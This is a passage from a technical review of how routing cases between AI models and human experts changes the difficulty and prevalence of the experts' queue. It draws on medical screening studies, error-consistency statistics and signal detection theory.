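When a test moves to a setting with higher prevalence, its sensitivity usually rises and its specificity falls, as happened with the Pap smear. In high-prevalence settings, people with the disease tend to have more advanced cases, which are easier to detect, and people without it are more likely to have symptoms or conditions that resemble it. In the simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, shifting the bell curve towards higher values also raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, by up to about 30 percentage points.

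The largest test of the pattern is *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which covers 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Murad and colleagues ranked the studies in each meta-analysis by prevalence and divided them into quarters. The odds of detecting the disease in a patient who had it were 1.47 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest, while the odds of correctly clearing a patient without it were only 0.47 times as high. For a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest quarter, this would mean about 85% and 81% in the highest.

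These are averages, and individual tests often differ from them. An earlier review of 23 meta-analyses found a significant association between prevalence and accuracy in only about a third of them. Specificity tended to fall as prevalence rose, but sensitivity followed no consistent pattern. In the *H. pylori* study, sensitivity differed greatly at similar prevalence.

The association also does not prove that prevalence itself changes accuracy. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence may partly be a proxy for disease severity, and that errors in the reference test could also contribute to the association. They could not account for differences between studies in the cut-off for a positive result. People who read tests may also call a case positive on less evidence when they expect more disease.

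### Referral and routing compared

The nearest medical equivalent of a router is a general practitioner who decides which patients a specialist will see. Both usually select a group with a higher share of diseased patients, but the specialist's accuracy depends on which diseased and non-diseased patients arrive. The next table applies four kinds of selection to the 1,000 patients in the worked example and keeps the reader's accuracy on each kind of patient unchanged. In the referral row, the general practitioner sends on 55 patients with advanced disease, 15 with early disease, 40 who are clearly healthy and 60 whose condition resembles the disease.

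| Selection | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the reader sees everyone | 10% | 81% | 95.8% |
| Referral by a general practitioner | 41% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Router settles 50 advanced and 700 clearly healthy cases | 20% | 67% | 84.5% |
| Router settles only 700 clearly healthy cases | 33% | 81% | 84.5% |

Referral produces the usual pattern because patients with advanced disease are the most likely to have symptoms that prompt a referral. A router that decides obvious positives as well as negatives, like the one in the Danish mammography simulation, removes those patients from the queue, so sensitivity falls even though prevalence has doubled. Routers that decide only negatives, such as the software in Scotland's eye screening service, work more like referral, but they do not add easy positives to the queue.

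A router's mistakes can also make the expert look better. Suppose the router in the last row also wrongly clears 10 patients with early disease. The reader's sensitivity rises from 81% to 83.3% on the remaining 90 diseased patients, because the missing patients were among the hardest to diagnose. Yet the reader now finds 75 diseased patients instead of 81. The same can happen when a general practitioner fails to refer someone with early disease.

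If cases are selected before an expert sees them, that selection can account for all of the expert's apparent success. Kane describes a 1986 field study of drug-recognition examiners in which ordinary police officers had already arrested the drivers on suspicion of impairment. The examiners concluded that all 173 drivers had taken drugs, and they were right about the 94% who had drugs in their blood. Simply assuming that every driver in the sample had taken drugs would have been just as accurate.

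Referral changes more than the mix of patients. A specialist may also have a referral letter and earlier test results, which can alter how the specialist judges the same evidence, as the Pap smear readings suggest. An expert who receives cases from a router may see the same images as before, with or without the model's score. Studies of referral also compare different patients, and often different doctors and equipment. The decisions an expert makes on the deferred cases when no router is used are therefore a better guide to a router's case-mix effect than differences between clinics.

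## Whether cases that are hard for models are also hard for experts

A router usually defers the cases the model is least sure about, so the case-mix effect depends on whether those cases are also hard for the expert. Some causes of uncertainty affect both the model and the expert, while others affect only the model.

### Why a model may be unsure

A case may be hard because the input lacks the information needed to settle it. If a scan is blurred, neither the model nor an expert who sees only that scan can be very accurate, but an expert who also knows the patient's history may find the case easy. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, asked students to classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Six students saw each image, and their average accuracy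 was 93.9%. Ho-Phuoc expects they would have done better with larger images, because a deer can look like a horse at 32 by 32 pixels.

Experts may also disagree about the right answer when the input is clear. *Angular Visual Hardness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes images that confuse people because of poor lighting or distortion from images whose category is ambiguous. On a disputed case, an expert's measured accuracy is only their agreement with the reference answer. If a panel splits 70 to 30 and the majority view becomes the reference, the panel's average accuracy will be 70%, however skilled its members are. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared nine physicians with an AI model at finding signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on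 414 chest X-rays. Each physician was tested against the majority view of the others. On the quarter of X-rays where at least two of the others dissented from the majority, physicians were 70% accurate, compared with 84% on the rest. The model's accuracy fell too, from 90% to 68%.

A case can be unfamiliar to the model but ordinary to the expert, for example when a hospital buys a new type of scanner. Ho-Phuoc tested something similar by adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images. The best network's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 60.9%, while a person who classified 1,000 of the noisy images got 90.1% right. If the router defers cases because they are unfamiliar to the model, the expert's accuracy on them should be close to their usual accuracy.

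Other cases are rare for both the model and the expert, so neither has much experience with them. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) shows that deferral can achieve little when people lack the relevant knowledge. A model classified the images it was confident about on its own, and lay people judged whether its answers to the others were right. This raised accuracy from 86.1% to 88.6% on images of mostly familiar things, but only from 87.4% to 87.5% on photographs of 200 bird species. An expert who sees a disease for the first time may be in a similar position to the lay people judging the birds.

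Rare cases are not always hard, though. Acral lentiginous melanoma grows on the palms and soles. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) found that dermatologists recognised 16 of 19 melanomas of this type (84%), compared with 73% of all melanomas in the study.

A single confidence score cannot be used to tell which of these causes applies, so the queue will usually contain a mixture. Suppose half the cases in a queue are unfamiliar to the model, and the expert is 94% accurate on them. The other half are disputed, and the expert is 70% accurate on those. The expert's average accuracy is then 82%. If new equipment doubled the number of unfamiliar cases, the average would rise to 86%, even though the expert's accuracy on each kind of case stayed the same.

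### Error consistency

To measure whether two decision-makers fail on the same cases, researchers often use error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing people with neural networks. It applies Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard statistic for agreement between raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

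Observed agreement is the share of cases that both get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if their errors were independent, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for accuracies p and q. A κ of 1 means the two err on exactly the same cases, 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

Suppose an expert is 94% accurate, a model is 92% accurate, and both are wrong on 2% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the counts are:

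| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 880 | 60 | 940 |
| Expert wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Observed agreement is 0.90, and chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.08 = 0.8696. Kappa is therefore 0.0304 / 0.1304, or about 0.23. Even with a kappa this low, the expert is right on only 60 of the model's 80 errors (75%), compared with 880 of its 920 correct answers (96%). If the errors were independent, the expert would be right on 94% of both groups.

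The same arithmetic converts any published κ into an expert's accuracy on the model's errors. If the expert's overall error rate is e and the model's is d, the expert's error rate on the cases the model gets wrong is

e + κ × (e + d − 2ed) / (2d).

In the example, this is 0.06 + 0.19 = 0.25.

The formula also shows why κ is a poor way to compare models of different accuracy. Suppose a much better model is wrong on only 1% of cases, and the expert is wrong on all of them. Then κ is 0.27, hardly more than before, although the expert's accuracy on the model's errors has fallen from 75% to zero. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that κ can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal, and that it is 0 if exactly one of them is perfect. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's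 κ with people must therefore approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%.

Estimates of κ are also imprecise. Simulations by Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, which is more cases than many studies with human participants can collect. When they reanalysed earlier experiments, they still found the general difference between people and machines, but many of the reported differences between individual models were not statistically significant.

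### How often people and models make the same errors

Early measurements found little overlap. Geirhos and colleagues used data from ten people who saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. On images that combined one object's shape with another's surface texture, κ averaged 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Networks resembled each other much more. ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system. More recently, *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those in models' training data, found κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Both studies used deliberately unusual images, so their figures may not apply to experts working on ordinary cases.

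The melanoma study by Heinlein and colleagues is closer to expert work. Its main comparison covered 1,571 skin lesions that looked suspicious enough for doctors at German university hospitals to remove them. Dermatologists had diagnosed each lesion while examining the patient, an AI system classified photographs of it, and pathologists established what it was. From the published totals, one can work out how often the dermatologists were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

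| | Dermatologists right when AI right | Dermatologists right when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 458 of 602 (76%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |
| Other lesions | 545 of 618 (88%) | 215 of 300 (72%) |
| All lesions | 1,003 of 1,220 (82%) | 236 of 351 (67%) |

Kappa for all lesions was only about 0.15, but the dermatologists were 15 percentage points less accurate on the lesions the AI got wrong. The difference was largest for melanomas. A dermatologist who received only the melanomas the AI had missed would have recognised fewer than half.

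The overlap was smaller in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, a study of CIFAR-10 images by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023). One of their networks was 85.0% accurate, the human annotator they paired with it was 81.9% accurate, and at least one of the two was right on 95.8% of images. The annotator was therefore right on 72% of the images the network got wrong and 84% of those it got right, which gives a κ of about 0.10. The networks learned from human annotators' labels, including the mistaken ones, which may have made the networks' errors more like those of humans.

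In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study of 30 mammograms, the AI did poorly on seven cases and most of the radiologists were wrong on six, but only one case was in both groups. Chance would produce an average overlap of 1.4 cases, so the study shows no sign that the same cases are hard for both, though 30 cases are too few to rule it out.

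### Model confidence and human accuracy

A router defers cases based on the model's confidence, so it also sends the expert many cases that the model would have decided correctly, and the expert tends to do better on these. Suppose the router in the 1,000-case example defers 200 cases, including 60 of the model's 80 errors. If the expert is right on 75% of those errors and 96% of the other 140 cases, their accuracy on the deferred cases is about 90%, only about 5 points below their overall average. The drop will be larger if, among the cases the model gets right, the expert also finds those with low model confidence harder than those with high confidence.

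Liu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between a model's confidence and human accuracy. When they fitted straight lines to accuracy against model confidence, the slope was 1.00 for 13 models and 0.11 for human annotators. The annotators were less accurate than every model overall but more accurate on the images the models were least confident about. Replacing one network's low-confidence answers with one annotator's answers raised accuracy from 85.0% to 90.1%.

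However, haste or inattention among the annotators may partly explain this weak relationship. Their accuracy was about 82%, while Ho-Phuoc's students reached 94% on images from the same collection. If many of the annotators' errors were careless, those errors would occur on easy and hard images alike and obscure a stronger link between human accuracy and model confidence.

Chen and colleagues measured human difficulty by how often annotators selected an image as an example of its category. Across about 30,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this frequency had a rank correlation of 0.325 with the probability that ResNet-50 gave to the true category. It correlated slightly more strongly with their own score, angular visual hardness, at 0.36 in absolute value. The network represents each image and each category as a direction in a space with many dimensions. The score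 is the angle between the image and its true category, divided by the sum of the angles between the image and every category, so a higher score means a harder image. A router can't compute either measure, because both require the true category. The correlations are also modest, so either measure would often rank two images differently from people.

The relationship is much stronger in the two medical studies. Heinlein and colleagues divided the lesions into five levels by the AI's confidence and reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

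| AI's confidence | Lesions | Dermatologists' balanced accuracy | AI's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 240 | 62.4% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 371 | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| 3 | 309 | 79.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 419 | 81.3% | 94.3% |
| 5 (highest) | 232 | 92.8% | 97.9% |

The dermatologists' sensitivity was 97% at the highest level and 43% at the lowest. They still outperformed the AI at the lowest level, so deferring those lesions to them would have improved on the AI's decisions. But a hospital that expected them to match their overall balanced accuracy of 78.1% on the deferred lesions would have overestimated their performance by nearly 16 points.

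In the chest X-ray study, the AI was unsure about 20.8% of the images. Physicians were 69.8% accurate on these, compared with 80.8% overall, and the AI was 59.6% accurate. Letting the physicians decide these images and the AI decide the rest gave an accuracy of 86.9%. It would have been about 89% if the physicians had matched their overall average on the images the AI was unsure about. Both the physicians and the dermatologists made their diagnoses without any routing, so both drops in accuracy come from which cases were selected, not from any effect of routing on the experts.

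Disagreement between two models is another possible sign of difficulty, but the images that cause it can be either recognisable or meaningless to people. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) created images on which two models confidently disagreed. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until, for example, one model detected a 7 but not a 3 and the other detected a 3 but not a 7. When both models were ordinary classifiers, trained only to map images to labels, the result was often meaningless to people. When one was a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like, the image was almost always a digit that people could recognise. At least one model was confidently wrong each time, so a router that relied on that model's confidence would not have deferred the image. These images are artificial, and ordinary test images cause little disagreement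 of this kind.

### Human difficulty and model accuracy

Liu and colleagues also sorted the images by how long people took to label them and by how much people disagreed. Both human and model accuracy fell sharply on the images that took longer or caused more disagreement. The models therefore did worse on images that were hard for people, although people did reasonably well on images that were hard for the models.

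These two results are compatible if some cases are hard for both models and people and others are hard only for models. Suppose 100 images are hard for people and 300 are hard for a model, with 80 in both groups. Then 80% of the images that are hard for people are also hard for the model, but only 27% of the images that are hard for the model are also hard for people. Only the 27% matters for a router that defers the model's hard cases, and a study that starts with images that are hard for people does not measure it.

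In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) compared how long networks and people took to recognise images. The networks were trained with a penalty for each additional processing step, but could spend more steps on some images than on others. On CIFAR-10 images, the time a network used had a rank correlation of 0.30 with human reaction time, or 0.26 after the researchers controlled for image difficulty. Its correlation with disagreement between people was 0.16. The networks were slow to recognise horses, which people identified quickly. Reaction time is also only an indirect guide to accuracy, because slow answers can be right and quick ones wrong.

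The melanoma study found the opposite asymmetry, with the AI's confidence a better guide to the dermatologists' accuracy than their confidence was to the AI's. As the dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses rose from the lowest of five levels to the highest, their balanced accuracy rose from 51% to 90%, while the AI's rose only from 75% to 82%. The results may differ from those on CIFAR-10 because the melanoma study measured difficulty for humans by a doctor's stated confidence, rather than by labelling time or disagreement among dozens of people.

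Physicians in the chest X-ray study felt unsure about 5.6% of images. They and the AI were both uncertain about 1.7%, not much more than the 1.2% expected by chance. So on most of the X-rays where the AI was uncertain, the physicians did not feel unsure, even though they were wrong about 30% of the time. An organisation therefore cannot rely on its experts to notice that the cases they receive have become harder.

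### Whether better models leave experts a harder remainder

A common argument is that experts' remaining work will get harder as models improve, because the models will learn to handle the easier cases and the ones they still get wrong will increasingly be those that everyone gets wrong.

Whether this happens depends on which errors the improvement removes. In the 1,000-case example, the model made 80 errors, and the expert was also wrong on 20 of those cases. If a new version corrects 40 of the 60 errors that the expert would have caught and no others, the expert's accuracy on the remaining errors falls from 75% to 50%. If it corrects half of each kind, the expert's accuracy stays at 75%. If it corrects 15 of the 20 shared errors and no others, the expert's accuracy rises to 92%. This might happen if the model learned from biopsy results to recognise cancers that experts overlook.

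Ho-Phuoc's results partly support the argument. All six students were right on 7,929 of the 10,000 images, and the three best networks made these errors:

| Network | Overall accuracy | Errors on all images | Errors on images all six students got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 95.3% | 467 | 206 (44%) |
| Residual network with added training technique | 96.2% | 382 | 167 (44%) |
| Wide residual network with the same technique | 97.0% | 304 | 108 (35%) |

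From the first network to the last, errors fell by almost half on the images that everyone found easy but by only a quarter on the rest. A larger share of the remaining errors was therefore on images that people find hard, though this shift happened only in the second step. More than a third of the best network's errors were still on images that no student got wrong.

The 13 models that Liu and colleagues tested, whose accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 90.0%, do not show such a shift. Calculated as before, the annotator's accuracy was 74% on the least accurate model's errors and 73% on the most accurate model's. It was between 69% and 74% for the other 11 models, with no steady decline as model accuracy rose. The models differed mainly in their training method for handling wrong labels, so comparing them may be a weaker test than comparing generations of models. The networks in both studies are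 several years old, and all of this evidence concerns images rather than text.

Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks had lower error consistency (κ) with people on ordinary photographs. This result does not settle whether the errors of better networks are more peculiar to machines, because κ has a lower ceiling when a network approaches perfect accuracy and only two people had classified these photographs. The high consistency between networks of different designs is stronger evidence that networks make errors peculiar to machines. If networks share weaknesses that people lack, replacing one network with a slightly better one may leave many of those weaknesses in place, and an expert can still correct the resulting errors easily.

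A better model can also make the queue harder because the organisation may use it to defer fewer cases. In the melanoma data, if the AI had deferred the three lowest confidence levels (59% of lesions), the dermatologists' balanced accuracy on the deferred lesions would have been about 71%. It would have been 64% with the two lowest levels (39% of lesions) and 62% with the lowest alone (15%). The AI was the same throughout, so the decline came only from deferring fewer lesions. An organisation that kept its deferral rate constant as its model improved would avoid this effect but save less of its experts' time.

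The argument fails most clearly when the inputs change. On clean images, the best of Ho-Phuoc's three networks made errors on harder images than the other two did. With added noise, however, it was wrong on 39% of images, most of which a person could probably have classified. Similarly, if a hospital's model had been sending radiologists only the most difficult scans, a change of scanner could fill their queue with easy ones, provided that the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

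## How routing changes the share of positive cases the expert sees

A router can change the share of positives in the expert's queue as well as its difficulty. This affects the expert's average accuracy even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

An expert with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% is right on 92.5% of cases when 10% are positive, but on only 85% when 40% are. Experts may also change their decision thresholds in response to a different prevalence, which would be a behaviour effect.

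### The queue-prevalence formula

Bayes' rule gives the share of positives in the queue:

prevalence in the queue = overall prevalence × P(deferred | positive) / P(deferred)

Here P(deferred | positive) is the share of positive cases that the router defers, and P(deferred) is the share of all cases that it defers. Prevalence rises if the router defers positives at a higher rate than cases in general, and falls if the rate is lower. Since P(deferred | positive) cannot exceed 1, prevalence can rise to at most 1 / P(deferred) times its original value. A router that defers half of all cases can at most double prevalence, while one that defers 5% could raise it twentyfold.

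The same relationship holds in terms of odds:

odds of a positive in the queue = overall odds × P(deferred | positive) / P(deferred | negative)

Deferral therefore works like the result of a diagnostic test, and the ratio of the two deferral rates is its likelihood ratio.

### Clearing likely negatives

In one common design, the model clears the cases that are probably negative and the expert sees the rest. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this a rule-out scenario in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. This design raises the share of positive cases the expert sees, as long as the model clears a larger share of the negatives than of the positives.

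Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, simulated this design with mammography exams that radiologists had already read. An AI system scored each exam from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. Clearing every exam with a score of 5 or less removed 47% of the exams from the radiologists' workload, along with 7% of the cancers. If screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 exams, 5.58 of those 6 would remain among the 530 exams left to read. Prevalence would then be

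6 × 0.93 / 0.53 ≈ 10.5 per 1,000.

A more cautious cut-off of 2 cleared 17% of the exams and 1% of the cancers, which would give a prevalence of about 7.2 per 1,000 among the remaining exams.

The 7% figure may be too high for screening. The exams came from nine earlier studies that deliberately included many cancers, and only about half were from screening. Doctors had found some of the cancers by palpation, ultrasound or other means, and these may be harder to see on a mammogram. A lower figure would mean fewer missed cancers but would barely raise the queue's prevalence, which would reach only 11.3 per 1,000 if the model cleared no cancers.

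A Spanish trial has since used this design in live screening. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the exams. The trial's abstract, which cancer.fr reproduces, gives a detection rate of 7.3 cancers per 1,000 exams with AI and 6.3 without it. Radiologists did not read the low-risk exams, so with the AI strategy they must have found roughly 22 cancers per 1,000 exams they read.

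### Acting on likely positives and deferring the middle

In a rule-in design, the model acts alone on likely positives, for instance by recalling a woman, and the expert sees the remaining cases. This lowers the share of positive cases the expert sees. A third design, used in the Danish simulation, combines the first two and sends the expert only the cases in the middle.

Data from Norway's breast screening programme allow a comparison of all three designs with the same AI and the same population. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, reported how many of the 5,977 cancers found at screening were among the exams the AI rated least and most suspicious. The 70% rated least suspicious contained 107 of them, and the 3% rated most suspicious contained 4,871. From these counts, the queues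 would be approximately as follows:

| Exams the model decides alone | Exams left for radiologists | Cancers in the queue | Cancers per 1,000 exams in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5,977 | 5.9 |
| Least suspicious 70% | 30% | 5,870 | 19.2 |
| Most suspicious 3% | 97% | 1,106 | 1.1 |
| Both groups | 27% | 999 | 3.6 |

Sending the expert only the exams with middle scores lowered the prevalence of cancer among the exams they saw, because the 3% of exams the model rated most suspicious contained 81% of the cancers. Clearing the least suspicious 90% of exams instead of 70% would reverse this result, because the expert would then see 683 cancers in about 7% of the exams, or 9.6 per 1,000.

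The size of the change also depends on which cases count as positive. If the 1,812 interval cancers were counted, prevalence would be 6.7 per 1,000 in the original middle queue and 7.7 overall. The queue's prevalence would be 12% lower than the overall figure, compared with 38% lower for screen-detected cancers alone.

If a calibrated model defers cases whose predicted probabilities fall in a middle range, the share of positives in the expert's queue must fall in that range too. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability p of being positive, a share p are positive. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that, with two classes, Chow's reject option defers a case when its probability of being positive lies between the rejection penalty c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, a calibrated model's queue must therefore contain between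 20% and 80% positives. Deferral would raise prevalence to at least 20% if 1% of all cases were positive, and lower it to 80% or less if 95% were.

The Norwegian cut-offs were much less symmetrical. Only 16% of the exams in the top 3% had a screen-detected cancer, so the exams in the middle group all had a low probability of cancer. Such a cut-off can still make sense for a recall, which leads to more tests rather than directly to treatment.

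If a model is poorly calibrated, the share of positive cases in the expert's queue can be well outside the range its scores suggest. Suppose half the cases in the model's training data were positive, but only 1% are positive in use. If positives and negatives otherwise look the same as before, scores of 20% to 80% correspond to true probabilities of about 0.3% to 3.9%. An organisation that routed cases with these scores to an expert, expecting a fairly balanced queue, would get one that was almost entirely negative.

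### Why routers over-defer rare classes

Pesenti and colleagues audited three deferral methods on four datasets. Besides Selective Prediction, they tested Compare Confidence, which also uses a second model's prediction of human error, and Realizable Surrogate, which trains the classifier and the deferral score together. They varied the coverage, the share of cases that the model decides itself.

In the chest X-ray dataset, 3.21% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, a router that deferred images at random would defer about 10% of the pneumothorax cases. Realizable Surrogate deferred 38.1% of them, Compare Confidence 46% and Selective Prediction 48.3%. If pneumothorax was as common in the test images as in the training images, 12% to 16% of the deferred images would show it, about four to five times the overall rate.

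All three methods deferred a disproportionate share of the minority class at every coverage level. At low coverage they deferred up to 100% of it, but it was more over-represented among the deferred cases at high coverage. This fits the limit of 1 / P(deferred) on over-representation, since a router that defers most cases can't raise the minority class's share of them by much.

For the other three datasets, Pesenti and colleagues made one class rarer in the training data and retrained the systems. They then measured that class's share of the queue at 90% coverage:

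| Dataset | Realizable Surrogate | Selective Prediction | Compare Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy images (2 classes) | 51.3% → 89.7% | 53.2% → 91.2% | 45.9% → 67.4% |
| Tweets, sorted by offensiveness (3 classes) | 47.2% → 92.5% | 47.4% → 91.9% | 50.2% → 89.8% |
| Everyday images (10 classes) | 5.6% → 29.9% | 6.8% → 27.3% | 6.5% → 33.0% |

The researchers changed the class balance only in training, so these shifts came from what the systems had learned, not from a change in the incoming cases. Two of the methods produced galaxy queues about as unbalanced as the 90% queues in the online experiment with human participants.

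Pesenti and colleagues suggest that models are less confident about the under-represented class and so defer its cases more often. One likely reason is that a model with few examples of a class learns less about how its members vary. Another is that the model learns how rare the class is, and therefore needs stronger evidence to predict it.

Suppose an X-ray has features that would justify a 95% probability of pneumothorax if half of all cases were positive. When only 3.21% of cases are positive, the same features justify a probability of 39%. An image with equally strong evidence against pneumothorax has a 99.8% probability of being negative. A confidence-based router would defer the first image to the expert and leave the second to the model.

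Over-deferral does not send every rare case to the expert. If the evidence would make pneumothorax only 70% likely were the classes equally common, the probability falls to 7% at the lower prevalence, and the model may confidently clear the case. At 90% coverage, all three methods left more than half of the minority-class cases with the model.

### The model's own mistakes

The queue-prevalence formula also applies to the model's errors, with "model wrong" in place of "positive". Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, from a study of an AI agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The agent was wrong on 88 of 551 acute-care cases (16%).

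The language model behind the agent then rated whether the collected evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis, without access to the diagnosis it had proposed. The system accepted the agent's diagnoses for the half of cases with the highest ratings and sent the rest to clinicians. Of the accepted diagnoses, 98.91% were right, and 85 of the agent's 88 errors (96.59%) were in the clinicians' queue. The agent was therefore wrong on about 31% of that queue (16% × 0.966 / 0.5), nearly double its overall error rate.

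A clinician who judged the agent by its overall record would trust its diagnoses too much on these cases. Qiu and colleagues warn that showing clinicians these error-prone diagnoses could cause automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. They recommend hiding the agent's diagnosis and reasoning by default.

How much routing concentrates the agent's errors in the clinicians' queue depends on how well the ratings identify those errors. On 274 cases from a wider range of specialties, the agent was wrong 52% of the time, and even in the top-rated half, 45% of its diagnoses were wrong. Its error rate in the clinicians' queue would have been 59%, not much above its overall rate.

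### Changes in prevalence after deployment

If the population changes but the model and cut-offs do not, the odds version of the formula gives the share of positives in the new queue. As long as positives and negatives look the same as before, the router will defer each group at its previous rate, and the odds of a positive in the queue will change in proportion to the overall odds. In the calculation from Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, doubling cancer prevalence from 6 to 12 per 1,000 would raise the queue's prevalence from 10.5 to about 21 per 1,000.

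The radiologists' workload would barely change, rising from 53.0% to 53.2% of exams, so one could not detect the shift from their workload. Mastrianni and colleagues explain that when a disease is very rare, the share of patients a model rules out is approximately its specificity. Larger differences between populations can change workload considerably. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of published studies, found that AI handled between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays alone, depending largely on whether the sample came from a general population or a group at higher risk.

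An organisation may also adjust its model to the new prevalence, which can change the deferral rates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, studied models that predict whether a patient with lung cancer will die within two years. In the training cohort, 59.8% of patients died within two years, compared with 28 of 123 (22.8%) in the test cohort. Their system used conformal triage, which lists the outcomes it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. It released a patient without human review if survival was the only outcome listed, and sent everyone else to a reviewer.

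With its original scores, a model based on clinical data released no patients, so the share who died was the same in the queue as in the cohort (22.8%). The researchers then shifted the scores to match the death rate in a small pilot group from the new cohort. Human review fell from 100% to 42.5% of patients, but the system also released 39% of the patients who died. By the formula, the share of patients in the queue who died rose to about 33% (22.8% × 0.61 / 0.425).

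The usual check for this method is how often the list includes the true outcome, and that fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Most patients survived, so good results for them masked the poor results for those who died. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome reduced the share of deaths among released patients, but only by sending 95.6% of all patients to review. Deaths would then make up about 23% of the review queue, almost the same share as in the whole cohort.

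For a second model, based on features of the patients' scans, the same correction made almost no difference. So the effect of a correction on the queue depends on the model as well as on the change in prevalence. These figures are averages over repeated random splits of the same 123 patients, and results varied widely between splits, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

A change in the mix of types among positive cases can also alter the queue. Qiu and colleagues tested their system on 181 patients with liver cancer, 25 of whom (14%) had the rarer of two types. The system accepted half the cases, all of the more common type, so the rarer type made up 28% of the clinicians' queue. In a larger group of 514 patients, 37% had the rarer type. The accepted diagnoses were 88.3% accurate in this group, compared with 98.9% in the first, and 70% of the model's errors reached clinicians, compared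 with 93%. The added patients may have differed in other ways, but when the researchers resampled the larger group to vary the share of the rarer type, accuracy on the accepted cases fell steadily as that share rose.

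## How experts' decision thresholds respond to the share of positives

When a router raises or lowers the share of positives in the queue, the expert may become more or less willing to call a case positive. This can happen without any change in skill, and signal detection theory gives a way to measure skill and willingness separately.

### Signal detection theory

The theory treats what an observer sees in a case as a single quantity of evidence, such as how suspicious a scan looks. Positives tend to produce more evidence than negatives, but both groups vary, so their distributions overlap. In the standard version, both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and discriminability, d', is the distance between their peaks. An observer with a d' of 0 is guessing, and a higher d' means less overlap.

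The observer calls a case positive when the evidence exceeds a decision threshold. Let t be the distance from the peak of the negatives' curve up to the threshold, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

Sensitivity = Φ(d' − t)

Specificity = Φ(t)

Raising t increases specificity and lowers sensitivity, while d' stays the same. Researchers usually work backwards from the observed rates. If z(·) is the inverse of Φ, then

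d' = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −[z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)] / 2

Here c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two peaks. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to call cases positive (a conservative threshold), and a negative c means the observer readily calls them positive (a liberal threshold).

The best threshold depends on the prevalence, p, and on the cost of each kind of error. An observer minimises the average cost by calling a case positive when its evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a positive as from a negative, where

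ln β = ln((1 − p) / p) + ln(cost of a false positive / cost of a miss).

If evidence from positives and negatives follows two equally wide bell curves, evidence at level t is exp(d't − d'²/2) times as likely to come from a positive as from a negative. Setting this ratio equal to β gives the threshold t = d'/2 + ln β / d'. Measured from the midpoint between the curves, the threshold is c = ln β / d'.

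Consider an observer with a d' of 2 for whom both errors are equally costly:

| Prevalence | Threshold | t | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ideal for 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 98% | 93% |
| 50% | Ideal for 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | Kept from 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 98% | 72% |
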